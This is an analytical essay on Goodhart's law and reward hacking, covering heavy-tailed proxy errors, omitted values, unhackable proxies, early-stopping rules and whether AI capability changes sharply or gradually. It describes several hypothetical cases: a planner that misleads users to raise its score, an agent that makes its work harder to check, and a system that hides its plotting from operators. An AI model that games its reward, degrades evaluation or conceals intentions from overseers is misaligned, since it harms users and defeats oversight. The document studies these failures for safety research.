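A planner that overrates one plan in a thousand does worse as it compares more plans, but that example doesn't show how much worse. When a system optimises a flawed proxy harder, the true objective may keep improving more slowly than the score, stop improving, or fall, perhaps without limit. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) calls it a weak Goodhart's law when the true objective stops improving and a strong one when it falls. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) adds a benign case, in which optimisation remains useful.

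El-Mhamdi and Hoang proved that the outcome of optimising a proxy depends critically on how often its errors are very large (the tail of the error distribution). Two proxies can be equally accurate on average but lead to quite different outcomes when a system searches hard for high scores.

### Large errors

Suppose a planner scores routes by how many minutes they save compared with the driver's usual one. The score M is the true saving G plus an error X:

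M = G + X.

Suppose also that G and X are independent, each with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 minute. If both follow a normal distribution, a route that scores s actually saves s/2 minutes on average, because the saving and the error have the same distribution and so account for equal shares of the score. The average saving therefore always rises with the score.

In the table, the true saving is still normally distributed, and only the shape of the errors changes. The exponential errors have density proportional to e^(−√2|x|), and the power-law errors have density proportional to 1/(1 + x²)². Both still have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Each entry is the expected true saving in minutes.

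| Score | Normal errors | Exponential errors | Power-law errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.10 | 1.24 |
| 3 | 1.50 | 1.34 | 1.51 |
| 4 | 2.00 | 1.41 | 1.34 |
| 6 | 3.00 | 1.41 | 0.77 |
| 10 | 5.00 | 1.41 | 0.42 |
| 20 | 10.00 | 1.41 | 0.20 |

With exponential errors, the true saving levels off at about 1.4 minutes as the score rises. With power-law errors, it peaks at a score of about 3 and then falls back towards zero. A route predicted to save ten minutes then saves 25 seconds on average, while one predicted to save three minutes saves a minute and a half. For scores of 1 and 2, the power-law proxy is the best of the three, so a developer who tested only ordinary routes would probably prefer it.

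We can see why from a route that scores 10. It might save five minutes and have an error of five, or save nothing and have an error of ten. A true saving of five minutes is about 270,000 times rarer than one of zero. Under the power law, an error of ten is only about 15 times rarer than an error of five, so the score is far more likely to come from an ordinary route with a large error. Under the normal distribution, an error of ten is about 19 quadrillion times rarer than an error of five, so the even split is much more likely.

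Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved general versions of both results. They call a distribution heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of x. Suppose that G and X are independent, that X has a slightly stronger form of this property, and that large values of G are sufficiently rarer than large values of X. If a system then accepts only options that score at least t, the expected true value goes back to the average for all options as t rises:

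E[G | G + X ≥ t] → E[G].

If instead the errors have a tail lighter than any exponential, and G has no upper limit, the expected true value rises without limit. Neither theorem covers exponential errors.

Kwa and colleagues call the return to average "catastrophic Goodhart", but it is much milder than a catastrophic failure in the sense used for the route planner. The user of the power-law planner loses the benefit of the search but is no worse off than with a random route. Independence guarantees this because a better route needs less luck to reach any given score, so selecting high scores can't favour routes that are worse than average. The true objective can end up below its starting level only if something that raises the score also makes the outcome worse.

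### Why a penalty for straying may not help

Developers who train a language model on human ratings usually try to limit such errors by keeping the model close to its original behaviour. They first train a second program, a reward model, to predict the ratings. The language model then learns to earn a high reward, minus a penalty for how far its answers have moved from the original ones. The usual measure of this distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

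D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log(P(x)/Q(x)),

where Q(x) is how often the original model gives answer x and P(x) is how often the new one does.

If rewards are heavy-tailed, a model can get an enormous average reward while barely diverging from the original model. Suppose the original model gives an answer worth a million points or more once in a trillion tries. A new model that gives such answers once in 100,000 tries, and otherwise behaves as before, raises its average reward by about ten points or more, with a divergence of only about 0.00015. Nearly all of its answers are no more useful than before, and the rare ones may be nonsense that the reward model scores highly. Kwa and colleagues proved that, with heavy-tailed rewards, for any average reward, however high, and any divergence limit above zero, some model achieves that reward within that limit.

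They also checked whether real reward models give such extreme scores, using two openly available ones. On 16,000 passages written by a chat model, the scores of the larger reward model, Starling 7B-alpha, looked roughly normally distributed. Its scores for random strings of text were harder to classify. The researchers then searched for text that it would overrate. If a model gave the best example they found as one answer in a hundred, its average reward would rise by only 0.026, at a divergence of 13.35. These two reward models therefore seem to be light-tailed, although the search could not cover every possible text.

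But light tails help only if errors are independent of true value, and they probably aren't. Leo Gao and colleagues had already found that true performance fell when language models were trained hard against small reward models, and Kwa and colleagues suspect this happened because the errors depended on true value.

They give an example of how little dependence it takes. In terms of the planner, suppose the score is exactly right for any route that differs from the usual one by more than a minute, in either direction. For the remaining, ordinary routes it has normal errors with a standard deviation of two minutes. The errors are light-tailed and average zero for every true saving. Even so, a score of 10 almost certainly belongs to an ordinary route with a lucky error, because a true saving of ten minutes is far rarer than an error of nine. The true saving therefore never climbs much past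 one minute. (The paper gives the limit as zero, but it should be one, since the better ordinary routes need less luck.)

### Values missing from the score

Holding the ambulance at a red light is the more serious kind of failure, because the same action raises the score and harms somebody. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models how leaving things out of a proxy can cause such harm. In the model, people value several attributes of the world, and more of each is better. A robot changes the world to increase a proxy that includes only some of these attributes. Resources are limited, so past a certain point the robot can increase one attribute only by reducing another. Each attribute has a lowest possible value.

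Their example is a website that recommends articles. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and the true utility is the sum of the four. The squares of the four numbers can add up to at most 100. The site starts with 1 each for revenue and engagement and 7 each for diversity and well-being, a total of 16. The proxy counts only revenue and engagement. As the site optimises them, it might pass through the point where all four attributes equal 5 and the total is 20, the highest possible. But the proxy can keep rising until revenue and engagement are each about 7.1 and the other two are 0, which gives a total of 14.1, lower than at the start.

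The paper's first theorem generalises this outcome. If the robot settles in a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy is at its lowest possible value, because the robot could lower any that weren't and use the freed resources to raise the proxy. This happens with any proxy that leaves something out, but it isn't necessarily bad, because the gains elsewhere could be worth more than the losses.

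A second theorem gives conditions under which the result must be bad. It requires compactness, which means roughly that changing the world far enough in any one direction eventually leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. Diminishing returns tend to produce compactness. For example, a tenth hour of entertainment is worth less than the first, while the sleep it displaces becomes more valuable. If compactness holds, then for any level of utility, however terrible, optimising the proxy will eventually push utility to that level or below, as long as an omitted attribute can fall low enough. This is true whichever search method the robot uses.

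The philosopher Sven Neth thinks that compactness is the wrong condition. Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, considers a world with two valuable features, happiness x and beauty y, where neither can be negative and

2^x + 2^y ≤ 20.

True utility is happiness plus beauty, but the proxy counts only happiness. Maximising the proxy yields about 4.25 units of happiness and no beauty. That is a loss for someone who started with 3 units of each, whose utility was 6, but a small gain for someone who started with 2 of each, whose utility was 4. Compactness holds in both cases, so it doesn't determine whether maximising the proxy does harm. The theorem guarantees harm only if beauty can fall far enough, and here it can't fall below zero.

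Compactness is also too demanding because it rules out any utility function with a limit on how bad things can get, and optimising a proxy can do harm even when there is such a limit. Neth instead proposes a condition called Actual Balance. It holds when some feature missing from the proxy is currently above its minimum, and every possible state with that feature at its minimum is worse than the present. The person with 3 of each meets this condition, because no state without beauty has a utility above 4.25, but the person with 2 of each doesn't. When the condition holds, the first theorem implies that full optimisation makes things worse than doing nothing.

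Neth's condition is better for deciding whether a proxy will eventually cause a loss, but it doesn't imply that the loss will be large enough to be catastrophic. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, the size of the loss depends on how far the omitted attributes can fall. They can't fall very far for a planner that only draws routes, since it can make a street noisy but can't empty anyone's bank account. Both arguments concern the long run, and neither establishes how soon the harm begins.

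Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell examined two remedies. If the robot can keep all the omitted attributes constant, every gain on a suitable proxy is a real gain. People can also replace the proxy at regular intervals, always including what currently matters most. This works if the robot doesn't waste resources, changes the world slowly compared with how fast people react, and leaves them able to change its proxy. Neth objects that people would need to measure the very attributes they left out because they couldn't measure them. A less ambitious plan would be to stop whenever things seem to be getting worse, which requires only that people can roughly tell whether things are getting better or worse and that the system lets them stop it.

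### Proxies that no optimiser can exploit

A developer might hope to avoid all this with a proxy that is simple but safe. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, worked out when one exists. A policy is a rule for what a system does in each situation, possibly with some randomness. A proxy is hackable if there are two policies a and b such that

proxy(a) < proxy(b) and true(a) > true(b).

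In other words, a system could switch from a to b and raise its score while reducing the true reward. If no such pair exists, raising the score can never reduce the true reward.

Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, where each clean room is really worth 1 point. A proxy that rewards the attic and bedroom but ignores the kitchen is unhackable, provided the robot either cleans a room or leaves it alone. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen together. Ignoring small differences in value can also be safe. If the rooms are instead worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that gives 1 point for each never reverses the true ranking of two outcomes. But if the kitchen is worth 3, cleaning it alone is better than cleaning the other two rooms, and the proxy ranks them the other way round.

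These proxies stop being safe once the robot can choose how often to clean each room. Suppose the proxy ignores the kitchen, and the robot always cleans the kitchen and cleans each of the other rooms half the time. Its proxy reward is 1 and its true reward is 2. If it stops cleaning the kitchen and cleans the attic 60 per cent of the time instead of 50, its proxy reward rises to 1.1 and its true reward falls to 1.1.

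A proxy is hackable if some change in policy raises the proxy reward but lowers the true reward. Skalse and colleagues proved that when a system can adjust its behaviour freely in small amounts, the only unhackable proxies are those that rank every policy exactly as the true reward does, and trivial cases in which the proxy or the true reward is the same for every policy. This is because expected reward is a weighted sum of how often the system does each thing, and if two sums have different weights, some small adjustment will nearly always raise one and lower the other. The result still holds if we consider only policies that already score well on the proxy.

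For a finite list of policies, however, there is always an unhackable proxy that is neither trivial nor a perfect copy of the true reward's ranking, though it need not be simpler than the true reward. A planner at step 0 chooses from a finite list of routes, so such a safe score exists in principle, but the theorem gives no reason to think that travel time in minutes is one.

The definition is deliberately strict, so a proxy counts as hackable even if the only reversed pair involves a policy that no training process would ever find. As the paper points out, an agent learning to wash dishes is unlikely to solve climate change by accident, so it hardly matters that the dishwashing score wouldn't reward that. Hackability also doesn't measure how much anyone would lose. It does show that simplifying a narrow task's reward isn't enough to make it safe if the system has enough freedom and people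 care about more than the task.

### Early stopping

Even if nearly every proxy is hackable, developers could still use one for a while and stop before it does harm. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024) gives a rule for when to stop, based on a geometric explanation of why the true reward falls as the proxy is optimised. The paper represents each policy as a point whose coordinates are how often the system takes each action in each situation. The points for all possible policies form a solid shape with flat sides. Each reward function corresponds to the direction in which that reward increases fastest.

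Suppose a walker wants to go north-east but has instructions to go north. In open country, each kilometre walked north brings about 0.71 kilometres of progress to the north-east. Then the walker reaches a fence that runs 30 degrees north of west. Each kilometre walked along the fence still gains half a kilometre northward, so the walker is still following the same instructions correctly, but it now loses about 0.26 kilometres of progress to the north-east.

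The shape has flat sides because a system can't take an action more than 100% or less than 0% of the time, and because its actions determine which situations it reaches. As optimisation continues, the system reaches more of these sides, and each one forces it to change direction again. The larger the angle between the proxy and the true reward, the more likely it is that one of these changes will be harmful.

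The stopping rule requires an upper limit, θ, on that angle. If a step makes an angle φ with the proxy's direction, it could make an angle of up to φ + θ with the true one. The step might therefore be harmful once φ + θ exceeds 90 degrees, or equivalently once

cos φ < sin θ.

A developer can calculate cos φ by dividing the proxy's rate of increase per unit of movement by the rate it would have without constraints. For the walker beside the fence, cos φ is 0.5. If the true direction may be up to 45 degrees away from the proxy's, sin θ could be as high as about 0.71, which is more than 0.5, so the walker should stop. If the true direction is certainly within 20 degrees, sin θ is at most about 0.34, and following the fence is still safe.

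Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule in small artificial environments such as grids and branching trees. Without the rule, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3 per cent of experiments. With it, this never happened. But the rule protects against the worst true reward that θ allows, so it often stops too soon. Stopping early lost between 10 and 44 per cent of the reward on average, depending on the size and type of environment. The loss was generally smaller when the proxy was close to the true reward. The falls were also less severe for short-sighted agents, which suggests that lengthening a system's horizon can make the same bad proxy more dangerous.

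### Finding the breaking point in advance

*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that nobody can know beforehand where optimisation will turn harmful. Whether it does depends on the tail of the difference between the proxy and the true objective. People can't write down the true objective of a general-purpose system, so they can't know that tail either. The paper concludes that optimisation of such systems needs a firm limit.

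The stopping rule shows that this is too strong as a general claim. A developer can use the rule without writing down the true objective, as long as they know that the objective lies within a certain angle of the proxy. The rule stops optimisation before it becomes harmful for any objective within that angle. This is enough for safety, even though the rule doesn't find the breaking point itself.

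The rule then depends on a good estimate of θ. If the true angle is larger than the developer believes, the rule may do no better than optimising without it. A reasonable estimate seems possible for a simple route planner. Its developers could ask drivers to rate a few thousand journeys, including some that the planner would never recommend, and compare the ratings with the minutes saved. The estimate would hold only for the choices available to the planner at the time. For a general agent, with no agreed list of possible actions, nobody has a credible value of θ, and here Maier and colleagues are right.

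They go further and call strong Goodhart failure a plausible default for general-purpose systems, because the difference can grow along all the dimensions that the proxy ignores. This doesn't follow from ignorance about the tail, since an unknown tail might be light, as the tails of the two reward models' scores seemed to be. Their suggestion of stopping early with a safety margin is also hard to apply, because a developer choosing the margin needs some idea of how far away the breaking point is, which is much the same information as θ.

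Developers can also look for the point where further optimisation becomes harmful by pausing at intervals to check the true objective with careful human judgments. This is acceptable when going slightly too far delays a few drivers by ten minutes, but it is much less useful if the first harmful step is irreversible.

### The capability trap, a conjecture

All these models assume that the scoring method stays the same while the system optimises. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, consider what might happen if a system can weaken the evaluation. They borrow a model from economics in which an employee divides limited effort between several tasks and neglects those the employer can't measure. They derive the same result for an AI agent whose evaluators check only some aspects of quality, assuming that the agent responds at least partly to the evaluation.

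They then conjecture that, above some level of capability, the agent would also try to make its work harder to check. Suppose e hours of honest work earn a reward of 2√e, so the 25th hour adds about 0.2 and the 100th about 0.1. If an hour spent confusing the evaluators always adds 0.1, an agent with 80 hours has no reason to spend any of them that way. An agent with the same goal and 200 hours would spend about half of them confusing the evaluators, because each honest hour after about the 100th would add less than 0.1.

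Wang and Huang conjecture that there is a "capability trap", a range just above this threshold in which a more capable agent would produce worse results for its owner because the harm from weaker evaluation would outweigh the benefit of the extra ability. They acknowledge that they haven't shown in general that the incentive to manipulate crosses the threshold only once, and that the trap also requires a sufficiently sharp transition. Their supporting assumption, that a fixed evaluation covers less as an agent becomes more capable, could also fail if better AI helps with the checking. The conjecture describes how capability could produce a tipping point, but it is not evidence that any system has one.

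### What would have to change with wider scope

Most of these results describe what happens when a system optimises harder or becomes more capable while its range of tasks stays fixed. They therefore can't show directly what happens when a route planner gains a booking service. Applying them to that case requires a further argument.

One part of that argument follows from how Skalse and colleagues define hackability, which is always relative to a particular set of policies. Adding policies to a set can't remove a reversed pair, but it can create one. In the earlier example, the proxy rewards only cleaning the attic. If the robot has time for just one room, the proxy is unhackable, because no single room is better than the attic by the true reward. Once the robot can clean two rooms, cleaning the bedroom and kitchen is better than cleaning the attic, but the proxy gives no reward for it. So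 as long as the proxy and the true reward stay the same, wider scope can make an unhackable proxy hackable, but never the reverse.

Wider scope makes errors heavier-tailed only if the new plans include some whose scores can be enormously wrong, but these plans can be rare. Suppose that 99.9 per cent of a system's plans have the normal errors from the table, and the other 0.1 per cent, which a new tool has made possible, have the power-law errors. Fewer than one in a thousand of the plans that score 3 use the new tool, but all except about one in 18,000 of those that score 10 do.

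The score must also be able to reach such extreme values. No plan can save more than 30 minutes on a 30-minute journey, which limits how far an error can mislead a planner at step 0. The money an agent can earn for its user has no obvious limit, and Kwa and colleagues note that financial returns are known to be heavy-tailed. Developers could cap the score, but a trading agent with capped rewards would have no incentive to pursue huge gains or avoid huge losses.

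Wider scope adds omitted values only if a new tool lets the system reduce something that people care about but the score leaves out, and if reducing it helps to raise the score. Control of traffic lights meets both conditions, because delaying the ambulance lets the user through. The ability to choose music for the journey probably meets neither. The possible harm then depends on how far the tool can reduce the omitted value, which developers can partly control. For example, an agent with a spending cap of £50 can't lose its user's savings, even if its score ignores money.

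Wang and Huang are the only ones here who make scope itself the variable. They assume that each tool adds at least one aspect of quality to check, and that a fixed share of the pairs of tools add another. If every pair does, a system with T tools has at least

T + T(T − 1)/2

aspects, which is 15 for five tools and 1,275 for fifty. Suppose developers can afford two checks per tool. They cover two thirds of the aspects in the first case and about 8 per cent in the second. As long as spending on evaluation grows more slowly than the square of the number of tools, the covered share eventually approaches zero.

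This supports the worry that scope can grow faster than testing, but the result depends mostly on the assumption about pairs. A calendar and a parking service may interact in important ways, while a calendar and a music player may hardly interact at all. The calculation also counts aspects without weighting them by importance. Wang and Huang argue that a single overall score can't solve the problem because it provides only one dimension of feedback. But their own measure of what the owner wants is a single number, and an agent that maximised it would do exactly the right thing. A single score is dangerous when it omits something important or gives it the wrong weight, and adding tools makes that more likely only if the evaluators' understanding doesn't keep up. Connecting a planner to a general-purpose model might even make the score a better measure, since such a model has information about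 the importance of ambulances that a table of travel times lacks.

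## Sharp threshold or gradual change

Adding tools to a planner, or making it search harder, can change what it is able to do, what it chooses to do and how much harm results. Any one of these can change suddenly while the other two hardly change. People who disagree about whether AI will become dangerous gradually often seem to be thinking of different changes.

A planner's choices may change abruptly even when its capability grows smoothly, as when its predictions of drivers' responses are right 60 per cent of the time one month and 62 per cent the next. In the reward button case, a slightly better chance of success was enough to change the system's preferred plan from behaving well to taking control.

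Harm can have a threshold in the number of users, even if the system becomes no more capable and keeps making the same choices. At step 5, the system might reserve three parking spaces for each user. Suppose a city has 10,000 free spaces and other drivers need 7,000 of them. The first 1,000 users cause no harm, because the system reserves only 3,000 spaces for them. After that, each new user leaves up to three other drivers with nowhere to park.

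A jump in capability can cause a tipping point but is not itself one. This matters because most of the measurements people cite in the debate are of capability.

### Why the best plan can change suddenly

The mathematician Terence Tao has pointed out that picking the option with the highest score is unstable. Two ways of scoring can give typical options nearly the same scores and still have very different top options, because they differ on a few unusual ones.

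Route planning is unstable in a similar way. Suppose a driver can cross a river by a bridge in 30 minutes or a tunnel in 30.1. If roadworks add 0.2 minutes to the bridge, the planner switches to the tunnel. The shortest journey time rises by only six seconds, but the route is completely different. In general, small changes in road times can change the best route completely even though they change the shortest time only slightly.

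At step 4, where the developers score the planner on ratings or usage over several weeks, the same instability can do real damage. Suppose honest routing earns the planner 10 points a day. It could instead give bad advice to users with difficult trips until they leave. Their complaints cost it 30 points at the start, but the remaining users are easier to please, so it then earns 12 points a day. Over a horizon of H days, driving users away scores higher when

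12H − 30 > 10H,

which means when H is more than 15.

At 14 days, a planner that always picks the higher score routes everyone honestly, for 140 points against 138. At 16 days, it drives users away, for 162 points against 160. Suppose the true benefit to drivers is 10 a day with honest routing and 4 a day without it. Over 16 days, the switch reduces the true benefit from 160 to 64, while a developer looking at the score sees a two-point gain. The planner needed no new ability to do this, since it could also have driven users away at 14 days, but honest routing scored higher then. Pan and colleagues found sharp changes in trained systems, which they call phase transitions.

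The same switch can happen without a fixed end to the horizon. Researchers often use a discount factor β instead, so that each day counts β times as much as the day before. Honest routing is then worth 10/(1 − β) and driving users away is worth 12/(1 − β) − 30, so the planner switches when β passes 14/15, or about 0.933. A classical theorem generalises this to any problem with a finite number of states and actions. As *Blackwell optimality in risk-sensitive stochastic control* (2026) explains, the discount factors from 0 up to 1 divide into a finite number of segments, each with its own optimal policy. Looking further ahead therefore changes the best policy only when β crosses a boundary between segments, though the policy may then change completely. The theorem doesn't imply that the new policy is worse for anyone, and many such switches are probably harmless.

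Developers could try to stay below the boundary by keeping the horizon short. *Taking a responsible path to AGI* (Dragan, Shah and colleagues, 2025) mentions one such method, Myopic Optimization with Nonmyopic Approval (MONA), in which the system optimises over a short period and an overseer's approval has to account for the longer term. In the planner's case, a person would judge whether today's advice is good for next month's users, and the planner would never try to raise next month's score itself.

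### Turning the jump into a slope

The jump at 15 days depends on the planner always picking the higher score. Suppose it chooses partly at random instead, with odds of

exp((2H − 30)/10)

in favour of driving users away. The numerator is the difference between the two scores. The table compares the two kinds of planner.

| Horizon in days | Score for honest routing | Score for driving users away | True benefit a day, always picking the higher score | Chance of driving users away, choosing by odds | Average true benefit a day, choosing by odds |
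|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 90 | 10 | 27% | 8.4 |
| 14 | 140 | 138 | 10 | 45% | 7.3 |
| 16 | 160 | 162 | 4 | 55% | 6.7 |
| 20 | 200 | 210 | 4 | 73% | 5.6 |
| 30 | 300 | 330 | 4 | 95% | 4.3 |

The planner that chooses by odds changes gradually rather than at a sharp threshold. At 10 days it is worse for drivers than the other planner, because it already drives users away about a quarter of the time. But a developer who tests it at 10 days has a good chance of seeing the problem, while the other planner shows no problem until it switches.

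A system chooses by odds like these if its developers reward it for being somewhat unpredictable. It then maximises its expected score plus α times the entropy of its choices, −Σ p log p, where p is the probability of each option. In the example, α is 10. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) proves that, for any α above zero and under some technical conditions, a small change in the rewards changes the system's behaviour by at most a proportionate amount.

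A "proportionate" change can still be very steep. When α is 1, the chance of driving users away rises from 12 per cent at 14 days to 88 per cent at 16, which is almost a jump. Choosing at random also lowers the planner's score, so developers who want higher scores have a reason to reduce α. Whether the change is sharp or gradual therefore depends partly on how hard the system optimises.

Developers can also get some warning from a planner that always picks the best plan, by looking at the plans that scored almost as well. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) uses this idea for agents that are supposed to let people shut them down. By one of its measures, an agent is safe if every policy that scores within a margin ε of the best reaches shutdown within an expected N steps. The paper proves that safety in this sense doesn't degrade much if the change to the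 environment is small enough.

The planner scores driving users away 10 points below honest routing at a horizon of 10 days and two points below it at 14. The gap shrinks steadily, so it gives gradual warning of a sudden switch, but only for plans that somebody has thought to score. A new tool could also add a plan that beats all the existing ones by a wide margin. The theorem does not cover that case, because adding such a plan is not a small change.

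### How measurement can create or hide a threshold

Some apparent thresholds come from the way researchers measure a system. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an ability as emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so nobody can predict it by extrapolating from the smaller models. If dangerous abilities emerged this way, developers might get no warning.

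*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that the jumps came mostly from harsh scoring. Suppose a model gets each digit of a five-digit answer right with probability p, independently of the others, so that it gets the whole answer right with probability p⁵. As p rises from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9, the average number of wrong digits falls steadily from 2.5 to 1.5 to 0.5, but the share of entirely correct answers rises from 3 to 17 to 59 per cent. A small test exaggerates the effect. With only 20 questions, the model at 3 per cent has a better than even chance of scoring zero and appearing unable to do arithmetic at all.

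*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* tested whether sudden jumps in ability come from how answers are scored. It used four models from the GPT-3 family, which multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit ones. When each answer was marked simply right or wrong, performance on answers of four or five digits jumped with model size. When the same answers were scored by how many symbols needed correcting, performance improved smoothly. With more test questions, even the smallest model scored above chance on the right-or-wrong measure. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks for language models, more than 92 per cent of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two all-or-nothing metrics.

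Later work suggests that the choice of metric doesn't fully explain abrupt improvements. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports results on two multiple-choice exams, scored by accuracy and by two continuous measures, one of which Schaeffer and colleagues had used. All three scores improved abruptly once the model's error at predicting text fell below a certain level.

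The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) criticises the formula that Schaeffer and colleagues used to find possible jumps in BIG-Bench. The formula divides the range of scores by the median step between one model and the next. Four models that score 5, 10, 20 and 90 per cent get 85/10 = 8.5, which is below the cut-off for emergence, even though the last step, from 20 to 90, looks like a jump.

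Studies have also found abrupt changes inside models during training. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) describes Olsson and colleagues' analysis of 34 models. In every model with more than one layer, the ability to use earlier text to predict later text rose sharply after about 2.5 to 5 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of training. At the same time, the models formed "induction heads", components that find an earlier occurrence of a pattern and copy what came next. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that several continuous measures of a model's output, such as word length and vocabulary, changed abruptly together. These changes happened during the training of a single model, so they don't show that a larger model will suddenly have abilities that a smaller one lacks. But they are difficult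 to dismiss as a product of all-or-nothing scoring.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) offers a reasonable test for such claims. A jump is more credible if it persists when the metric, prompt and choice of data change, and if researchers can find a mechanism behind it. By that standard, the induction heads are a stronger case than most of the jumps in BIG-Bench.

Even a jump that comes entirely from the metric may matter in practice. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) notes that people often care about the all-or-nothing result. If a plan succeeds only when all five of its stages work, a system that gets each stage right half the time will rarely complete it, while one that gets each stage right 90 per cent of the time usually will. The smooth measure can help researchers predict the jump, but according to the paper, they may identify the right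 measure only after they have seen the jump.

An average can also hide a threshold. Suppose the planner from the horizon example operates in ten cities, and the initial loss from driving users away is 21 points in the first city, 23 in the second and so on up to 39 in the tenth. The planner then switches at a horizon of 10.5 days in the first city, 11.5 in the second and 19.5 in the last. As the developers lengthen the horizon from 10 days to 20, one more city switches with each added day. The average true benefit falls by only 0.6 each time, so a chart of it would look like a gradual decline, even though the drivers' benefit in each city drops from 10 to 4 all at once.

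### What counts as a small change to a program

In 2012, a commenter doubted that anyone could transform Google Maps gradually, and asked how gradual change would work in a discontinuous space, such as the space of computer programs related to navigation or general intelligence.

The objection has some force, because the amount of code that changes is a poor measure of how gradual a change is. Changing a single character in a route planner, from "less than" to "greater than", could make it look for the slowest route instead of the fastest. A programmer could also rewrite the whole planner in another language, and it might return exactly the same routes.

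Genetic programming, in which a computer makes random edits to programs and keeps the ones that work best, has the same problem. *Continuous Program Search* notes that small edits can cause large and unpredictable changes in behaviour. It proposes learning a space in which programs that behave alike are close together, and searching there instead. The paper tests this on simple trading strategies, made up of rules for entering and leaving the market, and measures how far the search can move in the space before a program's actions change too much.

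Comparing systems by their behaviour is a good way to measure the distance between them, but the result depends on which situations are compared. Two planners that behave alike on ordinary journeys may differ once they control traffic lights. The comparison is harder still for neural networks. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that people specify how these systems learn, but not what they learn. A developer who trains a network for slightly longer has made a small change to the procedure, but can only find out afterwards how much the behaviour has changed.

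"Gradual" means little until someone specifies what is changing, and Kruel's question has no single answer for every way of dividing up the series. The question is still meaningful, because developers can change one quantity at a time, such as the horizon, the spending limit or the number of users, and see what happens.

Smaller steps can make some changes gradual, but not others. If developers lengthen the planner's horizon by an hour at a time instead of a day, the planner still switches just after 15 days, and the true benefit still falls from 10 a day to 4. Smaller steps only show more precisely where the switch is. But developers can limit the total harm by trying a longer horizon on 1 per cent of users before extending it to the rest. Similarly, the ability to make payments may arrive all at once, but developers can set a spending limit of £5 and raise it slowly.

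### A slide, an edge and a fall

Yudkowsky expects a sharp threshold however the steps are chosen. In a written discussion in 2021, Tallinn summarised this view as a "pit of generality", in which a system that gets close enough to the edge goes on improving until it far exceeds human intelligence. They divided the process into a slide, an edge and a fall. On the slide, systems get much better as developers increase things like training time and computing power. A system that slides far enough goes over the edge, and in the fall, its own improvements drive further improvement. Yudkowsky thought the slide might take months or a couple of years, but didn't expect the fall to take years.

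He was less certain about where the threshold was. He thought that a system well above the level of the mathematician John von Neumann, if it could access its own code and test altered copies of itself, would almost certainly cross it. Less capable systems might cross it too, but the less capable the system, the less sure he was. He also accepted that AI could have strange, uneven effects on the world for some time before any system reached that point.

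In this picture, capability can improve smoothly and still affect the world abruptly. Yudkowsky thought that capabilities might improve slowly for years without speeding up economic growth, right up to the disaster.

He also described a threshold in what a system chooses to do. A developing system might realize that it could gain by taking control before it realized that it should hide this from its operators. He thought this order more likely than not, perhaps with a large gap between the two realizations. During the gap, the operators could see the system plotting. When the visible plotting stopped, they might conclude that their latest round of training had fixed the problem. If they measured safety by counting visible plots, the count would improve just as the system became more dangerous.

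Tallinn saw some evidence that the slide isn't very steep. Evolution would have favoured a superintelligence that made as many copies of itself as possible, yet evolution had been stuck at roughly human intelligence for at least ten thousand generations. AI research had also spent years on the slide without reaching the edge. Tallinn admitted that many other factors could explain this. Yudkowsky thought the best argument for relatively slow progress was that AlphaGo lost a game in its 2016 match victory over the Go champion Lee Sedol. A program that had leapt straight past human ability would presumably have won every game.

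The metaphor's weakness is that it doesn't give anyone a way to measure the distance to the edge. A developer could see the same results for a long time whether the slide levels out or ends in a drop.

### Google DeepMind's assumption and its critics

In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Google DeepMind bases its safety plan on the more optimistic assumption that general capabilities will improve fairly smoothly and predictably as developers add computing power, data and research effort. If this holds, the company can test its safety methods as it goes along and prepare for the next few increases in scale, without having to protect against arbitrarily powerful systems from the start.

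The continuity assumption relates capabilities to inputs such as research effort, rather than to calendar time. If AI systems take over much of the research, research effort could rise sharply, and capabilities could jump from one month to the next without violating the assumption. Even a fall of the kind Yudkowsky described might count as continuous if enough automated research went into it. Google DeepMind expects that AI would also have to help with the safety work for preparation to keep pace.

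The assumption allows some surprises, as long as jumps in ability aren't too large, too frequent or too general. A model shouldn't go from hopeless to reliable at a task in one step. Surprises should be rare enough for developers to deal with each one, and a jump in one narrow ability matters less if other abilities still limit the system.

Average scores across many tasks are much easier to predict than scores on individual ones. In one analysis that Google DeepMind cites, researchers used models trained with a twentieth of the computing power to predict the average error on 17 tasks to within one percentage point. After searching the literature on emergence, the company found only a few cases where a model's accuracy rose from chance to more than 90 per cent. Its two examples, GPT-3 on mathematical word problems and GPT-4 on a task designed to trip up language models, both followed a roughly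 tenfold increase in computing power. Smaller increases might have revealed intermediate results.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* considers threshold effects the most compelling argument against gradual change. Perhaps some level of coherent reasoning makes many new abilities possible at once. For example, asking a model to reason step by step helps only above a certain model size. Its reply is that average performance with this technique still improves smoothly with size, and that other technologies also have thresholds, yet rarely progress suddenly.

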